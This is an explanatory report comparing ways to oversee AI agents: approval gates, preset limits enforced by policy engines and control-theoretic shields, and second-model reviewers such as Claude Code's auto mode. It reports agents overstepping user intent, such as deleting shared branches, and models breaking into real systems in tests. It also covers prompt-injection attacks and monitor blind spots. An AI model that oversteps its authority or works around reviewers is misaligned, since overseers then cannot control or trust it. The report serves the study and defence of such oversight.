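| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Under the exemption for existing systems, a company that first sells its screening software in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without these controls as long as its design does not change significantly. The European Union also made two exceptions for products. The Commission may limit Article 14 where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. For machinery, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, which must apply by August 2, 2028.

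### When the stop comes too late

The main objection to supervision is that the harm may happen before the person can stop it. If the restocking agent emails the warehouse's customer list to the wrong supplier, the manager may see it on the display within seconds and still be too late. An operator watching a ship's gun that has selected a friendly aircraft may have time to recognize the mistake but not to stop the gun from firing.

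Supporters reply that supervision is meant for loops whose effects are slow or reversible, and software development fits that description well. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted a turn, so most of their corrections came after the agent had finished. Correcting the agent late does little harm when the code is still on the developer's computer and nobody depends on it.

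Even supervisors who often correct an agent can miss a dangerous error until the time to intervene has passed. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. Yet the code they kept had 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. The projects and users may have differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision.

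The reply also requires somebody to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones in advance, as an approval gate does. Wu and colleagues found that developers want something similar. When they asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A company could supervise an agent's ordinary work and keep an approval gate for irreversible actions, provided those actions can wait for approval.

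Fast, repeated actions are harder for a person to supervise, because the damage adds up before anyone notices. If a faulty restocking agent placed a €5,000 order every minute and the manager took 20 minutes to notice, the warehouse would have committed €100,000 by the time anyone pressed stop. The agent's weekly budget of €40,000, if enforced, would stop it after eight orders, even with nobody watching.

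## The view that limits should be set in advance and enforced by machinery

Supporters of preset limits want people to make most decisions about a loop in advance. People decide which actions the loop may take and under what conditions, and a program then checks each action before it takes effect. The weekly budget that would halt a faulty restocking agent after eight orders is one such limit, because a person set it before the first order.

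### Approving rules instead of actions

Companies already set limits for their staff in advance. A purchasing department tells a new buyer which suppliers to use and how much they can spend, and nobody approves each routine order. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that institutions delegate "by ratifying rules rather than every individual action" and propose doing the same with AI agents. An agent might be allowed to draft a message but not send it, disconnect an infected computer but not delete its data, or hold an airline fare but not buy the ticket.

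The case for machinery is stronger when a loop runs too fast for a person to keep up, because a small program still can. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model translates a company's written policies into rules once, and a simple program then applies them to every action the agent attempts. Each check took 3 microseconds on average over 1,801 replayed actions. The researchers also tested a checker that uses a language model to read the dialogue and judge each decision that would change something. It needed 347 model calls in 250 simulations, while the rules needed none after the translation.

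### Keeping the check outside the deciding model

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it into the agent's instructions, for example "place no order above $10,000". But the same model then chooses the order and interprets the limit, and anything else it reads can affect both. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document the agent opens (prompt injection). *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that instructions alone cannot reliably prevent this once an agent has powerful tools, and that developers should build the limits into the surrounding system.

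Asking the agent whether it is within its limits is not much use either. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that current AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. People, by contrast, often admit that they are unsure, and their colleagues learn to notice when they hedge.

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) gives a theoretical argument for an outside check. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never breaking the spending policy. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, would therefore let the agent's code compute but not act. The code produces a structured description of the action it proposes, such as an order to supplier 14 for $4,000, and a separate component either performs the action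 or refuses. That component only has to compare a few fields with a rule, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent's program will do.

Sending every effect through one checkpoint helps with routes that nobody thought of. In one of McCann's examples, a filter checks an agent's outgoing email for sensitive data, but the agent puts the data into a web address and opens that address in its browser, which the filter does not cover. A single checkpoint would also receive the browser request. McCann says that such a design covers each capability by construction. Each capability would be checked, but the checkpoint would stop the leak only if a rule covered the contents of web addresses. McCann accepts the general point that a system with a bad policy will faithfully carry it out.

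The argument also requires that the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. An agent that holds the supplier's password can log in and order directly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes designs that prevent this by giving the passwords to an intermediary, which uses them only for requests it has validated.

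### Defining what a loop may do

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take on its own its delegation envelope. An action a belongs to the envelope D only if it passes four tests:

D = {a : semantic(a) and evidentiary(a) and procedural(a) and institutional(a)}

They illustrate this with an agent that has to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. Under the semantic test, the action must fit the task, which here means getting the right traveller to the meeting on time. Under the evidentiary test, the agent must use the current travel policy and seat availability less than 15 minutes old. The procedural test covers the method, such as checking the policy before holding a fare. The institutional test covers permission. The agent may act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, with a fare increase of at most $200, so it has to ask before holding a seat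 that costs $250 more. Even an ideal flight fails if the agent chose it using an outdated policy.

Some of these tests have no certain answer. An email about "the meeting" might mean Tuesday's or Thursday's. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb require enough confidence that the action passes all four tests:

Pr(all four tests hold) ≥ α(R)

Here R is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose each test has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that all four pass is then about 81%. That might be enough to hold a fare, which the agent can release again. It would not be enough to buy a ticket if the threshold for purchases were 95%, because each test would then need an almost 99% chance of passing. The rule depends on reliable probability estimates, and the paper warns that these can be miscalibrated or gamed. The paper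 is conceptual and reports no experiments.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, define "bounded decision authority" by means of two filters. The authors, who work at the bank Santander, start from the set D of all the decisions an agent could make. A constitutional filter C removes whatever the institution forbids outright. An authority filter A then removes whatever this particular agent may not do at present, given its role and the risk of the situation:

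decisions the agent may make alone = A(C(D))

The agent must escalate a decision that passes the constitutional filter but not the authority filter. A decision that fails the constitutional filter is prohibited, and no one can approve it. In a hypothetical case, a credit agent might grant a €10,000 loan by itself and escalate a €15,000 loan, but it could never take an applicant's religion into account, even if a senior manager told it to. The proposal also makes authority harder to gain than to lose. An increase needs documented human approval, a time limit and later recertification, while a violation can trigger an immediate cut. This makes sense because a mistaken cut usually causes some delay, whereas a mistaken increase can do damage before anyone reviews it.

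Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, apply a similar division to a hospital agent that prepares patients for discharge. The agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may propose discharge instructions, which a clinician must approve, but it may never sign a discharge order. Arora and colleagues also specify when the agent must stop, for instance when chart data has been missing for two hours. Without such a condition, the agent might keep trying.

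*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives human approval less power than the Santander proposal does. Its framework, AgentBound, collects separate verdicts based on the agent's authorization, the owner's rules and the terms of the site where the action would take effect, then applies the strictest one. A refund within the agent's spending limit may still need a manager's review, or may fall in a period when the owner allows no refunds. The manager's review satisfies the owner's rule but cannot raise the spending limit. To allow a larger refund, somebody would have to issue a new authorization. This is slower, but it prevents a manager who approves requests out of habit from accidentally enlarging the agent's authority.

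### Narrowing authority while the loop runs

Fixed limits stay the same until somebody edits them. Continuous authorization, the method behind Shajari's example of the trading agent, recalculates limits whenever the reasons for trusting the loop weaken or recover. It separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. For example, test results from a calm market remain accurate during a crash but no longer apply.

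In Shajari's trading tests, the owner set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the system could not raise the agent's limit above it, however good the evidence. Evidence from normal conditions supported a limit of $10,000. When Shajari switched the market to an unfamiliar state, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice orders, with no real money. It restored the earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

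The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. If an order was approved under version 1 and version 2 is now in force, the checkpoint rejects it. In the tests, the order never reached the simulated broker. The same protection is harder to provide with an outside broker, because authority could still change between the last check and the broker's acceptance.

Shajari also ran two policies on identical evidence. The cautious policy set a $1,000 limit and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one set a $5,000 limit and let it continue. People therefore still have to decide how much to reduce the system's authority for a given loss of confidence. The tests also fed the change in the market directly to the system, so they don't show whether a monitor would detect a real disruption in time.

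### How a policy engine checks an action

A policy engine like the one in Tallam's design usually enforces the limits on an agent that works through software. An enforcement point intercepts the agent's tool call before it reaches the outside system and rewrites it in a standard form. *OpenKedge* (2026) uses Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, in which a request specifies the actor, the action, its target, and the circumstances. The engine compares the request with its rules. One sample rule forbids an agent from changing a system's operating status if a human operator has changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8.

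The engine then returns a verdict. *Faramesh* (2026) allows only three verdicts: permit, defer and deny. An action runs only on "permit". Without scores or partial answers, the enforcement point never has to interpret the verdict.

Machine enforcement guarantees that no action takes effect unless it satisfies the rules. This assumes complete mediation (every action is checked), that the facts in the request are true, and that the rules express what their writers meant. If a request contains a false stock count, the engine can reach the wrong verdict even when its rule is correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that its rules are an executable policy, not proof that the policy is complete.

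### A purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit

Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent place orders of up to $10,000 with suppliers whose insurance certificates are current. The agent proposes a $4,000 order from a supplier with a valid certificate. The engine finds that both conditions hold and permits the order, and nobody needs to review it.

The order may still be a poor one, since the agent chose the supplier. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) calls this influence "selection power" and distinguishes it from the authority to act.

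The agent next proposes a $12,000 order. The engine suspends it and passes it to the purchasing manager. The order passes the filter for what the company allows but fails the one for what this agent is authorized to do.

The next order is for $3,000, from a supplier with no certificate on file. Whether it goes through depends on how the rule is worded. "Refuse if the certificate has expired" allows the order, because there is no certificate to expire, while "Permit only if a current certificate is on file" stops it. The engine should defer the order rather than deny it permanently, so that the agent can request the certificate and try again. The engine should also check the company's own records for the certificate.

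Finally, the agent places thirty orders of $9,900 each. Every order is under the limit and every certificate is valid, so the engine permits them all and the company has committed $297,000. An engine that judges each request separately has no means of noticing. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design", meaning that it keeps no memory of earlier requests. The company therefore has to keep a running total elsewhere and add another condition:

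amount already committed this week + new order ≤ weekly budget

With a weekly budget of $40,000, the first four orders bring the total to $39,600. The fifth would bring the total to $49,500, so the engine escalates that order. If the company needed all thirty orders, this is a false stop, and the manager can raise the budget.

Storing this history takes little space. The engine in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) keeps a few values for each task, such as the number of steps so far and whether anyone has given approval, and updates them at every step. A spending total can be another. *Sapien* (2026) also checks the order of events, permitting a call only if the whole sequence so far fits the policy. A company could use this to require a delivery note before any payment.

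Orders that arrive together can still exceed the budget. If all thirty arrive at once and the engine compares each with an opening total of zero, all thirty pass. The engine has to take them one at a time and reserve the money for each before it checks the next. Zhou and Zhang report that one system with session budgets relies on the assumption that checks run one at a time. The engine must also keep the total for the company's account rather than the agent's session, or an agent that restarts will get another $40,000.

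### Limits on machines that cannot simply stop

When an engine blocks an order, the warehouse stays as it was, but a vehicle keeps moving after a steering command is blocked. A controller for a physical machine therefore needs a safe action to take in place of the one it blocks.

A shield enforces such limits by using a model of how each action changes the system's state. If the agent picks an action that could lead to a forbidden state, the shield blocks it and substitutes an allowed one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield keeps the system out of every forbidden state and never interferes with an agent that would have avoided those states anyway. Both properties hold only within the assumed model, so if the model leaves out ice on the road, the guarantee does not cover ice.

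In many settings the risk cannot be zero, and the owner can only limit its probability. Heck and colleagues prove that any shield must then either stop some agents that are within the limit or fail to guarantee it. In a simplified version of their example, a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the owner accepts at most a 50% chance of disaster. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one room is within the limit, but one that would choose it in both is certain to cause a disaster. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered, so it cannot tell what the agent would have done in the other. If it permits the disastrous action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit on the second agent. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would have chosen it only there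 and was therefore within the limit.

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) attributes to a 2001 paper by Sha, replaces the whole controller instead of a single action. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. A monitor watches the machine's state and hands control to a simple, verified controller before the state becomes dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the one it replaces. It might only brake and pull over a delivery vehicle, or, for the restocking agent, place the fixed weekly order that needs no AI.

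The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, needs 20 metres to brake, and takes 0.2 seconds to switch controllers. It covers 2 metres during the switch, so the monitor must act at least 22 metres from an obstacle. If a wet road increases the braking distance to 30 metres, a switch at 22 metres ends in a collision even though the monitor and both controllers work as designed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that switching conditions calculated in advance are only as good as the safety certificates behind them. The two controllers should also differ in design. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by identical copies.

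A control barrier function leaves the original controller in charge but corrects its commands. Engineers define a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to a wall, so that the machine is safe as long as h(x) is zero or more. In the form that *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives, the machine's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Each command must satisfy

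∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes under the command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin does. The inequality therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when the machine is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a version for systems that act in steps:

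h(next) ≥ γ × h(now), with γ between 0 and 1

If a robot is 10 metres from a wall and γ is 0.8, it may move at most 2 metres closer in the first step, 1.6 in the second and 1.28 in the third. After ten steps it is still more than a metre away, and it can never reach the wall, because each step must leave at least 80% of the remaining distance. If the controller commands a 3-metre move at the start, a filter reduces it to 2 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states the principle that the filter changes the command as little as necessary.

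The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe state and that the equations describe its motion correctly. It also assumes that some available command satisfies the inequality at every moment, which fails if the brakes are too weak. The method must be extended to handle measurement errors and delays, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) is one attempt to make it robust when the machine's state is not known exactly. A system can also be safe without being useful. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* studies undesired equilibria, in which a filtered system settles somewhere other than its goal.

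The purchasing budget works like a simple barrier, with unspent money as the margin. This margin is much easier to measure than a robot's position, but it reflects only how much was spent, not whether the purchases were sensible. Engineers can often define a collision, but a company would struggle to write a function that is positive for every sensible purchase and negative for every foolish one.

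### Cases that nobody foresaw

Mitchell and colleagues object that guardrails cover only what people foresaw. Supporters of preset limits answer first with default refusal, where the engine blocks any consequential action that no rule explicitly allows. Rule writers then need to list only what they want to allow. In one of Shajari's tests, an agent had permission to trade selected shares. The system refused its order for options, which were outside that permission, and its attempt to trade structured derivatives, which no rule mentioned.

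This works well against unfamiliar actions but less well against familiar actions in unfamiliar circumstances. In the purchasing example, a $4,000 order to a supplier that went bankrupt this morning would still pass every test.

Escalation can catch some of these cases if the rules include signs of trouble, such as a price twice as high as last time. Each added sign also sends the manager more harmless orders, and too many orders bring back the delay and approval fatigue that preset limits were meant to avoid. Armesto and Kolb call escalating everything "safe but unusable", but it is also unsafe if the manager stops reading. They propose measuring two kinds of error: unauthorised actions that go ahead without escalation, and escalated actions that the agent could have taken alone.

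An expiry date limits how long an outdated rule stays in force. Ibrahim and Li treat a delegation as a contract with conditions, so it might expire after ten seconds or apply only on secure hardware. Expiry improves a rule only if somebody reconsiders it at renewal. Arora and colleagues would also retest an agent's limits and escalation conditions after every model upgrade, since a change in the agent can undermine its existing limits.

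People can look for gaps in the rules before an accident exposes them. *ToolGuardian* recommends scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which testers alter a rule to see whether their tests detect the change. These methods find missing rules but cannot show that none remain. Records from markets, aircraft and other long-running systems are better evidence of how often the gaps matter.

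Some conditions are hard to reduce to fields and thresholds. A company may want its agent to grant only "reasonable" refunds, but whether a refund is reasonable depends on what the customer wrote and what went wrong. *Sapien* lets policy writers state such a condition in ordinary language and has a language model judge whether a request meets it. The condition can then cover cases its writers never listed, but the verdict is no longer a fixed calculation, and the model may have to read text written by the person who wants the refund.

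## The view that a second AI should review each action

Supporters of an automated reviewer want a second AI model to judge the actions that fixed rules can't settle. The reviewer reads what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, then allows or blocks the action. A person steps in only when the agent cannot find an acceptable way forward.

### Why a model should do the judging

Fixed rules cover only the conditions that a program can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public files of plain-language instructions that developers wrote for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules Yan found matched a control built into the product, depending on how close the match had to be. The product can block the exact command that publishes a software package, but it has no fixed control for "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has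 to judge what counts as a secret. Some of the unmatched rules need only extra code, such as a password scanner, rather than a model's judgment.

The same command can also be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes how the reviewer in the coding tool Cursor can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. A reviewer with access to the news might stop the purchasing agent's order to the bankrupt supplier.

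People can make such judgments too, but not hundreds of times a day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Many users avoid such interruptions by writing standing permissions. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written one by June 2026, and many of these permissions covered any Python program.

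Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also see an advantage in separating review from task work. An agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The main deployed example is Claude Code's auto mode. The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, describes a fixed order of checks. The user's or company's rules come first, and they can allow an action, block it or send it to a person. The program then allows most actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. Auto mode ignores standing permissions broad enough to allow any code, so that those commands also go to the reviewer.

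Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a reviewer that works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

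The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Without this material, the reviewer may be unable to trace a detail to its source. For example, if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

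When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions. In March, Anthropic ended unattended runs at this point because nobody was there to ask. According to its current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent now keeps working. An agent left alone overnight may therefore have no human backing up its reviewer.

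Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish its changes. The reviewer will block actions that break these limits, but it finds the limits by rereading the conversation at every check. In a long session, the program may condense the conversation and drop the message that set a limit, so the reviewer may no longer enforce it. The documentation recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

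### The developers' own error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Error | Quick filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | False stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

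The slower check removes most of the false stops, about 810 per 10,000 actions, but it also lets through harmful actions that the filter had flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

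The 17% figure represents about nine actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate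 of unrequested harm was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and did not say how many sessions it covered, so outsiders cannot work out the margin of error. The rates among flagged sessions also do not give the risk across all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and the rest did no serious harm, then serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode at the time. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual approval would look worse than it is. Session length could bias the result the other way, since a longer session in auto mode has more chances to go wrong.

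Other developers have published less. Cursor's reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer that blocked one action in 25 at random would match it. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Gomes and McPeak built a test set of 6,122 labelled cases from roughly 12 hours of staff sessions and added synthetic cases for rarer dangers, but they give no catch rate. OpenAI reports a catch rate of 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeager actions. In its sample of 720 reviewed actions, the reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way in four of these and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

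### The call for independent confirmation

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in March 2026 that he found AI-based protections unconvincing because they are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different verdicts. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In August, he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But auto mode had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and Willison wanted "more independent confirmation" of the company's claims about attacks.

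Those claims rested partly on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate of attacks on Codex from 19% to 6%. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

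Independent researchers have also tested ordinary requests without an attacker. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers then judged the same actions again with the user's limits spelled out.

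| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised actions approved once limits were stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

Under the original requests, none of the reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The test was hard because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. Stronger models did not reliably help, because nobody had stated the limits. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits spelled out, they proposed no unauthorised actions.

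A reviewer therefore still depends on people to set the agent's authority limits, though they can do so in ordinary language. The limits in this test were complete because the researchers took them from the answer key, but real users will forget some.

Yang and colleagues also found that reviewers miss more unauthorised actions when they cannot see what the agent has read. Even with the limits stated, reviewers missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they saw only the commands, which contained a job's number but not its owner. When they also saw the earlier results, they missed 4%. Auto mode hides such results from its reviewer, so it gives up some accuracy on honest mistakes in exchange for protection against attackers.

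### Blind spots that models share

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the bounds for two models that judge the same claims. If one wrongly accepts a share a of the false claims and the other a share b, then, unless their errors tend to offset each other,

a × b ≤ share that both accept ≤ the smaller of a and b

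Suppose two reviewers miss 10% and 20% of harmful actions. Together they miss 2% if their errors are independent, but 10% if the weaker reviewer misses everything the stronger one does. Earlier research found that models' errors are substantially correlated, and that the correlation increases as models become more capable. In this study, combining models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot.

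Reviewers can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models judging whether an agent should pay an invoice. If all three read the same invoice email, they amount to "one monitor counted three times". Comparing the invoice with the supplier's bank details in the company's own records would help more than adding a fourth judge.

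It is less clear how much this matters between an agent and its reviewer. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used one model for both jobs and missed 80% of unauthorised actions. Codex used two different OpenAI models and missed 93%. The products differ in too many other ways for these results to settle the question.

Otherwise capable models can miss simple errors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine models could spot a value of the wrong kind for the field requested. The models scored 60.9% on average, while a 20-line program scored 100%. With an added sentence specifying what to compare, the models also scored close to 100%. For conditions this precise, a short program is cheaper and more reliable than an AI reviewer.

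### Who reviews the reviewer

The audit record of an approved action looks the same whether the reviewer was right or wrong, so someone has to look for mistaken approvals another way. In 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, which the company found in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. A much wider search then found no other incidents of similar severity, but it too relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. These searches took place after the incidents and did not involve auto mode, but live reviewers can have similar gaps.

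People could review a sample of approved actions, though rare errors are hard to find this way. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, someone who reviews 300 has about a 26% chance of finding a harmful one. They would have to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Developers look for errors in several other ways. Cursor runs the same case repeatedly, and a mix of allows and blocks usually means the instructions are unclear. This catches inconsistency but not a mistake the reviewer makes every time. OpenAI tracks how often users override its reviewer and has people and AI systems attack it. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to test auto mode with synthetic attacks, then strengthened the reviewer. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

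None of these companies presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues say theirs should not count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic's main reply to critics is that a reviewer should be judged against what users would otherwise do. A reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request.

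Anthropic therefore advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that the company published, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

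## Whether people catch errors in time

Each of the four views assumes something about how often and how soon people stop harmful actions they are shown. The strict view relies on an approval gate, which protects only to the extent that approvers read carefully, so they must keep catching a high share of harmful actions throughout a long day. Supervision can still work when people misjudge single commands, if they notice that the work as a whole is going wrong while there is time to act. Supporters of preset limits expect people to judge better when writing a rule beforehand than in the middle of a task. Supporters of an automated reviewer predict that a model will stop more of the same harmful actions than a person would and will not tire.

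### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of that last prediction. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an artificial test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

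Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a tester as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If testers' errors were independent of auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

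The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and people who click quickly may be more likely than careful readers to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

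The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for developers at work. The testers had no project to lose, and a developer might recognise the folder that a command is about to delete. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which would have raised the figure. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result could reflect either a small group of careful people or a large group who are careful now and then. A company would address the first by choosing its reviewers better and the second by changing their working conditions.

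The 89% also warrants caution. Anthropic makes the product and gives no false-stop rate for the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also meant to be obvious. On the subtler maintenance tasks that Yang and colleagues used, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the unauthorised actions.

### A test in which people did better

People stopped far more in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action itself, and a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: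 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Overreaching actions stopped |
|---|---|
| The participant, action by action | About 60% |
| An automated reviewer | About 54% |
| The participant's own rules | About 40% |

The first group's catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. The first group faced only 18 requests, which described ordinary events instead of computer commands. They had also just practised on two examples of each kind of action. Perhaps most importantly, more than a third of the agent's actions were overreach, so participants who had refused one had good reason to expect another, and much more reason to stay alert than users of real agents do.

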